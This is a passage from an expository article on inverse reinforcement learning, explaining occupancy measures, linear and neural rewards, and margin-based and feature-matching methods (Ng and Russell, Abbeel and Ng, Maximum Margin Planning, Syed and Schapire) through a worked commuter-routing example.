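# Constrained optimisation in inverse reinforcement learning with neural network rewards

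## Learning a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from demonstrated behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down a reward, a numerical score for each thing that can happen, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns a high total. An IRL algorithm instead starts with behaviour, such as a person driving a car or flying a helicopter, and looks for a reward under which that behaviour makes sense. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, derived three early IRL algorithms. They wanted to use IRL to teach skills to machines and to find out what natural systems are optimising.

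A commuter can take two routes home. The ring road takes 18 minutes and has 2 stop signs, while the road through town takes 14 minutes and has 9. She takes the ring road. To plan routes for her, here or in a city she has never seen, a navigation system must infer her priorities from that choice alone.

Copying her turns would be simpler, and roboticists often train a policy to copy the expert's actions directly, which they call behaviour cloning. In this literature, "expert" means the demonstrator, whether or not she is skilled. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar city-driving example to show the weakness of copying. A robot that has learned to turn right at a particular junction has not learned what to do at a junction the expert never visited, while one that has learned to prefer fast roads with few stop signs can plan a route anywhere.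 *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) adds that a slight change in the environment, such as a different level of noise in how actions turn out, can make a copied policy unusable while the reward remains as valid as before.

### Return as reward times occupancy

Most IRL methods describe the expert's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states (where the car is, what the traffic is doing), a set of actions (turn, brake, carry on), and transition probabilities, which give the probability of each next state after each action. It also has a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. A demonstration is a record of the states the expert passed through and the actions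 she took there. The IRL problem is to infer the reward, given the rest of the MDP and a set of demonstrations.

The score of a policy is its expected discounted return:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a stop sign two steps ahead counts for 0.81 of a stop sign right now.

A second way of writing the return does most of the work in the theory of IRL. Define the occupancy measure of a policy as the expected discounted number of visits it makes to each state-action pair:

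$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t} \gamma^t\, P_\pi(s_t = s,\, a_t = a).$$

If a driver has an even chance of braking at a certain stop sign on step 2, and no chance of doing so on any other step, the occupancy of that pair is 0.5 × 0.81, or 0.405. Now write the expectation in the return as a sum over state-action pairs and swap the order of the two sums:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_t \gamma^t \sum_{s,a} P_\pi(s_t=s, a_t=a)\, r(s,a) = \sum_{s,a} \rho_\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a).$$

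The return is the sum of reward times occupancy. The occupancy measure $\rho_\pi$ accounts for the road network and the driver's habits, so for a fixed policy the return is linear in the reward values. To compare the expert with another policy, we multiply the reward by the expert's occupancy measure minus the other policy's, and check whether the sum is positive or negative.

### Linear and neural rewards

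An observer could try to learn a separate number for every state-action pair, but such a table says nothing about places the expert never went. Most methods therefore tie the numbers together with a formula. The traditional one is the linear reward,

$$r_w(s,a) = w_1\phi_1(s,a) + \dots + w_k\phi_k(s,a),$$

where a designer fixes the features $\phi$ in advance and the algorithm learns the weights $w$. For the commuter, two features will do, minutes and stops, and the weights say how much each one bothers her. "Linear" refers to the weights only. The features themselves can be as complicated as the designer likes. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adopted this form for tasks like driving, where people can list the things that matter but struggle to state the exact trade-off between them. In a well-known application that Arora and Doshi describe,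 researchers learned an expert helicopter operator's preferences over 24 features from recorded flights and used the result to teach a helicopter advanced manoeuvres.

If the designer leaves a feature out of the list, no choice of weights can make up for it. Arora and Doshi give the example of a car merging into a congested freeway, with a hand-written reward of +1 for actions that bring its speed closer to that of the neighbouring car and −1 for actions that do the opposite. This reward captures the need to match speeds but misses the need to keep a safe distance from the cars in front and behind. The designer also has to list interactions between features. If stop signs annoy the commuter mainly in the rain, "stops in the rain" has to be a feature of its own, and 24 basic features already have 276 pairs.

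For some inputs, nobody has a good list of features from which to build a reward. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that even putting a peg into a hole has a non-trivial reward function when the input is camera pixels. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) mentions a language model that should always speak politely. Politeness is easy to recognise but extremely hard to write down as a score.

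This is why a neural reward $r_\theta(s,a)$, the output of a neural network with learned weights $\theta$, is appealing. The network can take an image or a passage of text as input, and its inner layers act as features that training adjusts along with the rest of the network. A reward can also be nonlinear without a neural network. Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011), in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, observed that most earlier IRL algorithms used linear rewards, and replaced the weighted sum of features with a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model for fitting unknown functions. Their method still needed a designer to supply the features, but it learned which ones were relevant.

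The occupancy formula also holds for a neural reward, so the return of a fixed policy is still a weighted sum of reward values. But those values are no longer linear in the parameters the algorithm learns, which causes much of the difficulty.

### Why behaviour does not settle the reward

Let $w_1$ be what a minute of driving costs the commuter and $w_2$ what a stop costs her, and ignore discounting. If the ring road is at least as good for her as the town, then

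$$18w_1 + 2w_2 \le 14w_1 + 9w_2, \quad\text{or}\quad 4w_1 \le 7w_2.$$

So if she dislikes driving time at all, a stop bothers her at least as much as 34 extra seconds on the road. But she might dislike stopping much more than that, or not care about time at all. The inequality also holds when $w_1 = w_2 = 0$.

The zero solution exists for any expert, because if the reward is zero everywhere, all policies earn the same return and are therefore all optimal. Arora and Doshi credit Ng and Russell with first noticing this, and it is still a standard warning in papers such as *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026). IRL is underdetermined because many rewards are consistent with the same behaviour, and more data from the same expert in the same environment does not necessarily distinguish between them.

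Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Neither doubling a reward nor potential shaping changes which policy is best. Potential shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, for any bounded function $\Phi$ of the state. Along an endless trajectory, the discounted shaping terms cancel except for $-\Phi(s_0)$, which is the same for every policy that starts in $s_0$. Gleave and Toyer are concerned instead with rewards that agree wherever the expert went and disagree elsewhere. Two such rewards explain the commuter's trips equally well but may lead to quite different routes in a new city, where the learned reward was supposed to be useful.

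Knowing the expert's policy perfectly would not help either. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates a result for experts who maximise return plus a bonus for acting randomly, a common model of imperfect people. If such an expert follows the policy $\pi_t(a \mid s)$, then every reward of the form

$$r_t(s,a) = \log \pi_t(a \mid s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[\nu_{t+1}(s')] + \nu_t(s)$$

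explains it exactly, and $\nu$ can be any function of time and state that is zero at the end. That leaves one free number for each state at each time step.

An IRL method therefore needs an additional criterion for choosing a reward. Ng and Russell chose the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from the alternatives. Later work has used other criteria. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, in *Offline Inverse RL*, follow a recent line of research that postpones the choice and estimates the whole set of feasible rewards. The early methods mostly used constraints to choose the reward.

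### Constraints, convexity and the inner problem

A constraint is a condition that every acceptable answer must meet. The commuter's inequality is one. In general, calling the expert optimal amounts to one inequality for each policy $\pi$ she might have followed instead:

$$\sum_{s,a} \rho_E(s,a)\, r(s,a) \;\ge\; \sum_{s,a} \rho_\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a),$$

where $\rho_E$ is the expert's occupancy measure. The all-zero reward passes every one of these tests, since 0 ≥ 0. It fails as soon as the expert has to win by a positive margin, and that is the idea behind margin methods. Another family of methods requires the learner to match the expert's average features.

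Extra constraints can be impossible to satisfy, even in theory. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the criticism that margin methods require the demonstration to beat every alternative by a fixed margin. If a commuter takes the ring road on Monday and drives through town on Tuesday, with nothing else different, no reward can make each route beat the other, so the method has to allow some violations.

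Whether a computer can solve such a problem depends heavily on whether it is convex. In a convex problem, the average of any two acceptable answers is also acceptable. For example, the weights (1, 1) and (0, 1) both satisfy the commuter's constraint $4w_1 \le 7w_2$, and so does their midpoint (0.5, 1). Every local minimum is also a global minimum, so an algorithm can solve the problem by moving downhill until it reaches a minimum. It finds the downhill direction from the gradient, which is the list of slopes of the objective, one for each unknown. A small enough step against the gradient lowers the objective. In a non-convex problem, the same procedure still finds a local minimum, but it may be a poor one.

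Another difficulty is the amount of computation required. To check whether a candidate reward explains the commuter's route, the algorithm must find the best route under that reward. This is called the inner problem, and it is a complete planning or reinforcement learning problem. Gammelli and colleagues describe the usual IRL algorithm as a loop that updates the reward, improves the policy for the new reward, and repeats until both converge. A method that solves the inner problem fully on each iteration may have to do so hundreds of times before it produces a final reward.

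### Four costs and a verdict

When people say that an IRL method does not scale, they may have any of four costs in mind.

- The number of constraints. In an MDP with finitely many states and actions, the number of deterministic policies is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. A town with 20 junctions and three exits at each has about 3.5 billion of them, and an algorithm that wrote out one inequality for each would never get started.
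- The number of reward parameters. The commuter has two weights and the helicopter had 24. A neural network can have millions, and a solver that is comfortable with a few dozen unknowns may be useless at that size.
- The cost of each inner problem. Arora and Doshi find that solving the MDP dominates the time of each iteration. The work is polynomial in the size of the MDP, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe a state. Six variables with ten values each already make a million states.
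- The reliability of convergence. A method can be cheap at every step and still oscillate, or settle on a bad reward.

The number of demonstrations matters as well, but that burden falls on anyone who learns from an expert, with or without constraints.

Courses often treat these difficulties as one. Sergey Levine, the first author of the Gaussian process paper, teaches in his Berkeley deep reinforcement learning course, CS 285, that margin-based IRL is a "messy constrained optimization problem" and ill suited to deep learning. This view is plausible because deep learning normally computes a loss on a small batch of data, adjusts every weight against the gradient, and repeats this many times. That routine has no natural way to handle billions of hard inequalities, especially when finding the violated ones requires planning a route. Solvers that do handle long lists of inequalities, such as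 those for linear programs, expect the unknowns to enter in a simple way, and the weights of a neural network do not.

Still, some of the difficulty may have little to do with constraints. Gammelli and colleagues describe the same alternation between reward and policy for margin methods and for their main alternative, maximum-entropy IRL, which models the expert as a noisy optimiser. Finn's lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which are mostly about maximum-entropy IRL, describe early versions that still solved the MDP in the inner loop, and a later one, guided cost learning, that avoids this by updating the reward during policy optimisation. So if the inner problem takes most of the computation, dropping the margin constraints is not enough to avoid it. And if a neural network destroys convexity, it may do so for any objective that contains one. To judge whether the CS 285 verdict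 is right, we therefore have to examine each difficulty separately, starting with the linear case, where the constraints cause surprisingly little trouble.

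## Why linear rewards make the constraints tractable

The oldest of these methods avoids both the long list of constraints and the inner problem. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell began with a finite MDP in which the observer knows the expert's action in every state, and they gave each state its own reward. This table of rewards is a linear reward function with one on-off feature per state.

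### One inequality for each state and action

Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, set out the derivation step by step. Relabel the actions so that the expert takes action $a^*$ in every state, and let $P_{a^*}$ be the matrix of transition probabilities for that action. Put the unknown rewards in a vector $r$, and the expert's expected discounted return from each state in a vector $v$. Her return from a state is the reward there plus the discounted return from wherever she goes next, so

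$$v = r + \gamma P_{a^*}v, \quad\text{which gives}\quad v = (I-\gamma P_{a^*})^{-1} r.$$

The matrix in front of $r$ depends only on the transition probabilities and the expert's policy. An algorithm can compute it once, before it knows anything about the reward, and from then on $v$ is linear in $r$. The expert is optimal if no other action leads, on average, to more valuable states than hers does:

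$$(P_{a^*}-P_a)(I-\gamma P_{a^*})^{-1} r \succeq 0 \quad\text{for every other action } a.$$

The symbol $\succeq$ means that every entry of the vector on the left is at least zero, so there is one linear inequality for each state and each action the expert did not take there. Each inequality checks that the expert would not raise her return by taking that action once and then going back to her usual policy. These checks are enough because if no single departure raises the return, no combination of departures does either. The town with 20 junctions and three exits at each has 3.5 billion policies but only 40 of these inequalities.

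A driver can be in one of two places, A and B, and at each step either stays or moves to the other. She moves from A to B and then stays there for good. With $\gamma = 0.9$, her return from B is $10r_B$ and her return from A is $r_A + 9r_B$. The inequalities for the two places both reduce to $r_B \ge r_A$.

Plenty of rewards pass that test, including zero. To choose among them, Ng and Russell looked for the reward that separates the expert's action from the next best one by as much as possible, and they penalised large rewards. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result, with $F_{ai}$ for row $i$ of the matrix that multiplies $r$ in the inequality above:

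$$\max_r\ \sum_i \min_{a \ne a^*} F_{ai}\cdot r \;-\; \lambda\|r\|_1 \quad\text{subject to}\quad F_{ai}\cdot r \ge 0,\quad |r_i| \le r_{\max}.$$

Without the cap $r_{\max}$ the problem could have no maximum, since doubling $r$ doubles every gap. The penalty $\|r\|_1$, the sum of the absolute rewards, favours solutions in which most states have a reward of zero. The minimum in the objective is not linear, but the solver can replace it with one extra unknown per state that may not exceed any of that state's gaps. The result is a linear program, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, which fast and reliable solvers have handled for decades. Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, lists Ng and Russell's formulation under inverse optimisation, the search for an objective that makes observed decisions optimal. Dong treats the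 reward weights as the unknowns and the expert's optimality as the constraints.

For the two places, the objective is $2(r_B - r_A) - \lambda(|r_A| + |r_B|)$. The best solution sets $r_B$ to the cap and $r_A$ to minus the cap if $\lambda$ is below 2, and sets both to zero if $\lambda$ is above 2. Zhu and colleagues prove that every problem of this kind has such a threshold, and they recommend searching for a $\lambda$ just below it, which gives the simplest reward that isn't zero everywhere.

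They also tested the method on a 16 by 16 grid with five actions. The program had 2,560 inequalities, and an ordinary desktop processor solved it in 1.65 seconds. The best policy under the recovered reward agreed with the expert's in 94% of states. They report that other IRL algorithms generally take minutes on a grid of that size.

Komanduru and Honorio point out that the inequalities can be fragile when the transition probabilities are estimates. Each $F_{ai}$ can be treated as a point in space, and a reward that explains the expert is a direction at an angle of at most 90 degrees to every point. If the points surround the origin, only the zero reward works. If they all lie strictly on one side of a hyperplane through the origin, infinitely many rewards work, and some of them make the expert strictly better than every alternative. In the borderline case, non-zero solutions exist but always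 leave the expert tied with an alternative, and a tiny estimation error can remove all of them. Komanduru and Honorio therefore assume strict separation and find the reward with the smallest $\|r\|_1$ for which every gap is at least 1, which rules out the zero reward. For a fixed degree of separation, they prove that on the order of $n^2\log(nk)$ samples, with $n$ states and $k$ actions, are enough for the learned reward to make the expert optimal under the true probabilities.

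The linear program needs the expert's action in every state and a matrix with a row and a column for every state. An observer with a few recorded trips through a large city has neither. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, Ng and Russell's version for recorded trajectories replaces the table of rewards with a weighted sum of features and keeps a list of candidate policies. It chooses the weights that give the expert the largest reward advantage over the candidates, finds the best policy for those weights, adds it to the list, and repeats. The method therefore has to solve the inner problem again at each repetition, and Ng and Russell left open how many repetitions it would need.

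### Feature expectations

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answered that question by changing the goal to finding a policy that performs as well as the expert's under her unknown reward, whether or not the algorithm finds that reward.

Put a linear reward into the formula for the return. The weights are constants, so they come out of the expectation:

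$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, w\cdot\phi(s_t)\Big] = w\cdot\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\phi(s_t)\Big] = w\cdot\mu(\pi).$$

The vector $\mu(\pi)$ holds the policy's feature expectations, which are the expected discounted totals of each feature. If we ignore discounting, the commuter's ring road has feature expectations (18, 2) and the road through town has (14, 9). These values stay the same however much weight she gives to stop signs, so an algorithm can measure each policy once and then score it under any weights with a dot product.

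Now suppose the learner has a policy $\tilde\pi$ whose feature expectations are within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the expert's, $\mu_E$. Abbeel and Ng assume that the absolute values of the true weights sum to at most 1, which also keeps the length of $w$ at or below 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which says that a dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths,

$$|w\cdot\mu(\tilde\pi) - w\cdot\mu_E| \;\le\; \|w\|_2\,\|\mu(\tilde\pi)-\mu_E\|_2 \;\le\; \varepsilon.$$

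If the learner's trips average 18.3 minutes and 2.4 stops, their distance from the commuter's (18, 2) is 0.5, so the learner's return is within 0.5 of hers under every admissible set of weights. Many rewards explain the expert's behaviour, but this ambiguity does no harm here because a learner that closely matches her features does nearly as well as she does under all of them.

The guarantee holds for the MDP in which she gave the demonstrations. In a new city, the learner would need the weights after all.

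### The margin program and the projection method

To find such a policy, Abbeel and Ng alternate between weights and policies. Given the policies found so far, the algorithm looks for the weights under which the expert beats all of them by the largest margin $t$:

$$\max_{t,\,w}\ t \quad\text{subject to}\quad w\cdot\mu_E \ge w\cdot\mu^{(j)} + t \ \text{ for each policy } j \text{ so far}, \quad \|w\|_2\le 1.$$

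The algorithm stops if $t$ is at most $\varepsilon$. Otherwise it solves the inner problem for the new weights, adds the feature expectations of the resulting policy to the list, and runs the program again. Each round adds one constraint, and the algorithm never writes out the billions of others.

Each constraint is linear in $w$ because $\mu_E$ and $\mu^{(j)}$ are fixed vectors. The limit on the length of $w$ is quadratic, so the problem is a quadratic program, which is still convex. The same problem is solved by a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of points with the flat boundary that leaves the widest gap. Here the expert's feature expectations have the label +1, those of the other policies have the label −1, and $w$ is perpendicular to the boundary. Abbeel and Ng could therefore use existing support vector machine software.

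When the loop stops, for every admissible $w$ at least one policy on the list comes within $\varepsilon$ of the expert, but different $w$ may have different policies. A designer can pick a good policy from the list, or the learner can mix them by choosing one at random at the start of each trip and following it to the end. The feature expectations of a mixture are the weighted average of those of its members, so a second quadratic program can find the mixture closest to $\mu_E$. A mixture of at most $k+1$ policies is always enough, where $k$ is now the number of features.

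Abbeel and Ng's projection method avoids solving a quadratic program at each iteration. It keeps a single point $\bar\mu$, the feature expectations of the current mixture, and sets $w = \mu_E - \bar\mu$, the direction from the mixture to the expert. It then finds the best policy for $w$, draws a line from $\bar\mu$ to the new policy's feature expectations, and moves $\bar\mu$ to the point on the line closest to the expert.

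Suppose three policies are available, with feature expectations (0, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 3), and the expert is at (2, 2).

1. The method starts at (0, 0), a distance of 2.83 from the expert, so $w = (2, 2)$. The other two policies both score 8. Say the planner returns (3, 1).
2. The closest point to the expert on the line from (0, 0) to (3, 1) is (2.4, 0.8), and the distance falls to 1.26. Now $w = (-0.4, 1.2)$. Under these weights (3, 1) scores 0 and (1, 3) scores 3.2, so the planner returns (1, 3).
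3. The closest point on the line from (2.4, 0.8) to (1, 3) is about (1.74, 1.84), and the distance falls to 0.31.

After these steps the mixture still follows the useless (0, 0) policy about 11% of the time, and another round reduces the distance only to 0.28. An equal mixture of (3, 1) and (1, 3) matches the expert exactly, and the quadratic program finds it once both policies are on the list.

The successive weights would be poor estimates of the expert's reward. Under the first set, (2, 2), her policy ties with the other two for optimal. The second set has a negative weight on a feature she collects plenty of. The planner uses these weights only to find a policy that supplies what the current mixture lacks. Abbeel and Ng state that their guarantee covers the learner's performance and that the algorithm may not recover the true reward.

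### Bounds and tests

Their first theorem limits the number of rounds. If every feature lies between 0 and 1, both versions of the algorithm reach $t \le \varepsilon$ after at most

$$O\!\left(\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}\right)$$

rounds. The proof uses the geometry of the projection. The expert's feature expectations are an average of those of deterministic policies, so the best policy for $w$ lies at least as far as she does in the direction of $w$. A step towards that policy therefore always brings the mixture closer to her, by at least a fixed proportion for as long as the distance exceeds $\varepsilon$. The number of states appears nowhere in the bound. It does affect the cost of each round, since a planner has to solve the whole MDP.

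The second theorem concerns the number of demonstrations $m$, because in practice the algorithm has to estimate $\mu_E$ from recorded trips. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the expert with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough that

$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\log\frac{2k}{\delta}.$$

With 64 features, an error of a tenth of the largest possible return and a 5% chance of failure, the bound is about 100,000 trips, which is very pessimistic. Abbeel and Ng tested the algorithm on grids of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 square regions with one on-off feature each. A few regions had positive rewards, and 30% of moves failed and sent the agent in a random direction. The number of deterministic policies on such a grid has more than 9,800 digits, but the learner came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations. Three simpler methods needed far more, including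 one that copied the expert's action wherever it had seen her. The two versions of the algorithm converged at similar rates, with the projection method slightly faster.

In a second test, one of the authors drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, one of which was to hit as many other cars as possible. After 30 rounds, the algorithm reproduced every style. The reward weights for the policies the authors picked mostly made sense, with a negative weight on collisions for the careful style and a positive one for the aggressive style.

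These results weaken gradually as the features fit the true reward less well. If the true reward is a weighted sum of the features plus an error, the learner's additional shortfall is at most proportional to the largest error in any state. Using one feature for every state-action pair would eliminate the error, but $k$ would then equal the number of state-action pairs, and both bounds would grow with it.

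### Maximum Margin Planning

Abbeel and Ng's learner acts in the same MDP as the expert. In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) wanted weights that would also work on terrain the robot had never seen. They train on several maps, each with its own start, goal and expert route, and require the same weights to work on all of them.

For map $i$, let $F_i$ be a matrix with one column of features for each state-action pair. A policy with occupancy measure $\rho$ has feature expectations $F_i\rho$ and return $w^\top F_i\rho$. The method also needs a loss, which measures how far a policy departs from the expert's. For routes, a natural loss is the number of places that the planned route visits and the expert's does not. We can write it as $l_i^\top\rho$, with an entry in $l_i$ for each state-action pair. The constraints are then

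$$w^\top F_i\rho_i \;\ge\; w^\top F_i\rho + l_i^\top\rho \quad\text{for every policy's } \rho,$$

where $\rho_i$ is the expert's occupancy measure. The required margin grows with the loss. A route that leaves the expert's for one block has to lose by a little, and one on the other side of town has to lose by a lot. Without this scaling, the method would demand as much separation from a near-copy as from a completely different route.

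There is one constraint for every policy on every map, so the number is again exponential in the number of states. But if the expert beats the strongest competitor by the required margin, she beats them all. Ratliff and colleagues therefore keep only the most violated constraint, and add a slack variable $\zeta_i \ge 0$ that permits a violation at a price:

$$\min_{w,\,\zeta}\ \tfrac12\|w\|^2 + \frac{C}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\zeta_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad w^\top F_i\rho_i + \zeta_i \ge \max_{\rho}\,(w^\top F_i + l_i^\top)\rho.$$

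Here $n$ is the number of maps and $C$ sets the penalty for violating the constraints. Fixing the margin and minimising the size of $w$ has the same effect as fixing the size of $w$ and maximising the margin.

The maximum on the right is an ordinary planning problem. The loss is a sum over state-action pairs, so a planner can add it to the reward as a bonus. The best route under reward plus bonus is the one that violates its margin most. This method, called loss-augmented planning, finds a route that has a high reward under the current weights and also differs greatly from the expert's.

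The constraint is convex because the reward is linear in $w$. For each fixed $\rho$, the expression inside the maximum is also linear in $w$, and the maximum of any number of linear functions, even 3.5 billion, is convex. The expert's return on the left is linear in $w$ too, so moving it across the inequality leaves the problem convex.

### Two ways to remove the maximum

An ordinary solver cannot handle a maximum over all policies, so Ratliff and colleagues offer two ways to remove it. One uses duality. Planning is itself a linear program in $\rho$, because an occupancy measure only has to be non-negative and balance at every state: the visits to a state equal the probability of starting there plus the discounted arrivals from elsewhere. Every linear program has a companion, its dual, with the same optimal value. Here the dual has one unknown $v(s)$ per state. It minimises the average of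 $v$ over the starting states, subject to

$$v(s) \;\ge\; (w^\top F_i + l_i^\top)_{s,a} + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s') \quad\text{for every } s \text{ and } a.$$

Any $v$ that satisfies these inequalities gives an upper bound on the planner's best score. So if the expert's return plus slack is at least as large as one such bound, it is at least as large as the best score. The solver can search for $w$, $\zeta$ and $v$ together in a single quadratic program with one inequality per state-action pair and one more per map. The town with 20 junctions needs 61 inequalities. They are linear in $w$ and $v$ jointly only because the reward $w^\top F_i$ is linear in $w$.

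The compact program is still at least as hard as solving an MDP by linear programming, and for route planning there are much faster specialised algorithms, such as A*. The second way makes use of them. At the optimum each slack variable is exactly as large as it needs to be, so we can replace it by the size of the violation and move it into the objective:

$$c(w) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\max_\rho\,(w^\top F_i + l_i^\top)\rho - w^\top F_i\rho_i\Big] + \frac\lambda2\|w\|^2.$$

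This is the hinge form, after the hinge loss of support vector machines. It has no margin constraints, and it is convex, but it has corners at the weights where the planner switches from one route to another. At a corner there is no unique slope, so the method uses a subgradient, the slope of any straight line or plane that touches the function there and never rises above it. If $\rho_i^*$ is the occupancy measure that the loss-augmented planner returns for map $i$, then

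$$g = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n F_i(\rho_i^*-\rho_i) + \lambda w$$

is a subgradient. Apart from the last term, it is a difference of visit counts, translated into features. Each update plans a route on every map, counts what the planned routes pass through, subtracts the expert's counts, and moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction.

Suppose the commuter has a third option, leaving the ring road one exit early. The early exit has a loss of 1 and the town route a loss of 5, and the current weights add 1 to a route's cost for each minute and each stop. A planner that minimises cost already picks her route, the ring road. The loss-augmented planner subtracts the loss from the cost and picks the town route, because its cost is only 3 higher than the ring road's when it should be at least 5 higher.

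| Route | Minutes | Stops | Loss | Cost before | Cost minus loss | Cost after | Cost minus loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring road (expert) | 18 | 2 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 14.2 | 14.2 |
| Early exit | 17 | 4 | 1 | 21 | 20 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| Through town | 14 | 9 | 5 | 23 | 18 | 23.7 | 18.7 |

The town route takes 4 fewer minutes and has 7 more stops than the expert's. With a step size of 0.1 and without the $\lambda w$ term, the update lowers the charge per minute to 0.6 and raises the charge per stop to 1.7. The ring road now has the lowest total charge even after the planner subtracts the losses, so a single step has satisfied every margin.

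### Convergence and practice

Ratliff and colleagues prove that the procedure converges. With a constant step size $\alpha \le 1/\lambda$, and subgradients no longer than $G$,

$$\|w_{t+1}-w^*\|^2 \;\le\; (1-\alpha\lambda)^{t+1}\|w_0-w^*\|^2 + \frac{\alpha G^2}{\lambda},$$

where $w^*$ is the minimiser. The first term shrinks by a fixed proportion at each step. The second does not shrink, so the weights reach the neighbourhood of the optimum quickly and may then wander around in it. With steps that shrink in proportion to $1/t$, they converge to the optimum itself, but more slowly. Convexity is essential to this proof, since it is what makes the subgradient point away from the global minimum.

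The analysis also covers a robot that plans routes on $n$ maps, one after another, and sees the correct route after each attempt. If some set of weights would have satisfied every margin constraint, and the features are suitably scaled, the robot's total loss grows no faster than $\sqrt{n(1+\ln n)}$, so its average loss per map tends to zero as $n$ grows. The bound does not depend on the size of the maps.

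All these results assume an exact planner. In *(Online) Subgradient Methods for Structured Prediction*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich showed that an approximate planner guaranteed to reach a fixed fraction of the best score still yields an approximate subgradient of the maximum. They also showed that following approximate subgradients of the whole objective worsens the average loss by only a constant factor. They acknowledge that this second result does not quite apply to such a planner, because it requires a different approximation from the one the planner provides.

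Ratliff and colleagues tested the planner by training it on satellite images. From a single example route that kept to the road, it learned to follow roads in a part of the map it had not seen, and from one that kept to the trees, it learned to stay hidden. On maps made from laser scans, they compared it with a classifier that predicted the expert's next move directly. The classifier was right 70 to 85% of the time, but its routes matched the expert's poorly. Even at 85%, if the errors were independent, it would get 20 moves in a row right only 4% of the time. Maps on which a person had labelled areas as low, medium or high cost looked reasonable but also led to clearly worse routes.

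The hinge form matters for the CS 285 verdict because, by 2006, Ratliff and colleagues had already used it to turn the constrained problem into a loss that an algorithm can reduce in small steps, one map at a time if necessary. Each step requires calling a planner, but not a solver for constrained problems.

### The game and linear-programming versions

Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, noticed that Abbeel and Ng's guarantee has two sides. A learner that matches the expert's features does almost as well as she does, and also almost as badly. They proposed a game instead. The learner chooses a mixture of policies $\psi$, and an adversary chooses the weights that make the learner look worst in comparison with the expert:

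$$v^* = \max_\psi\,\min_w\,\big[w\cdot\mu(\psi) - w\cdot\mu_E\big].$$

The weights have to be non-negative and sum to 1, so the designer must know which features are good and which are bad. A designer who does not know can include each feature twice, once with its sign reversed. The payoff is linear in $w$ and in the mixture, so by von Neumann's minimax theorem the order of the two choices does not affect the value. If the adversary goes first, the learner faces a fixed reward and can do at least as well as the expert, so $v^*$ is never negative.

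The value of the game can be positive. Suppose the available policies are at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 3), and the expert is at (1, 1). Feature matching would aim for (1, 1). In the game, the learner's best choice is an equal mixture of the second and third policies, at (2, 2), which beats the expert by 1 on both features and therefore under any weights the adversary could choose.

Syed and Schapire solve the game by repeatedly raising the weight of each feature on which the learner lags behind the expert, lowering the others, and planning again. The number of rounds grows with $\ln k$ instead of $k\ln k$. The method also works without an expert, finding the policy with the best worst-case return.

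It still solves an MDP in every round. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, removed the loop by making the occupancy measure the unknown:

$$\max_{B,\,\rho}\ B \quad\text{subject to}\quad B \le \sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,\phi_i(s,a) - \mu_{E,i} \ \text{ for every feature } i,$$

together with the balance conditions on $\rho$. The solver raises the learner's worst lead over the expert, $B$, as far as it will go. This is one linear program, not much larger than the one for planning with a known reward, and in their experiments it was up to 100 times faster than the game-playing algorithm. It also returns a single policy instead of a mixture. To read off the policy, divide $\rho(s,a)$ by the total for state $s$. The same trick turns any mixture into a single policy with the same return: average the occupancy measures of its members, then divide.

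The method saves time, but it outputs only a policy for this MDP, not a reward function that a planner could use in another city. Of the methods described here for recorded trajectories, only Maximum Margin Planning is designed to produce weights for use elsewhere.

### Experts who make mistakes

Ratliff and colleagues objected that feature matching assumes an expert who acts nearly optimally in a known MDP and whose feature expectations the learner can nearly reproduce. They considered both assumptions strong. When the expert acts in the same MDP as the learner, exact matching is always possible in principle, because her own policy achieves it, however badly she drives. But the algorithm has only an estimate from a few trips, and there may be no policy that matches it. If the commuter's recorded trips average 17 minutes and 3 stops, no mixture of (18, 2) and (14, 9) reproduces that, because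 a mixture that averages 17 minutes has 3.75 stops. Abbeel and Ng deal with this by letting the algorithm converge to a small region around the estimate. This handles sampling error, but a matching learner will still copy the expert's bad habits.

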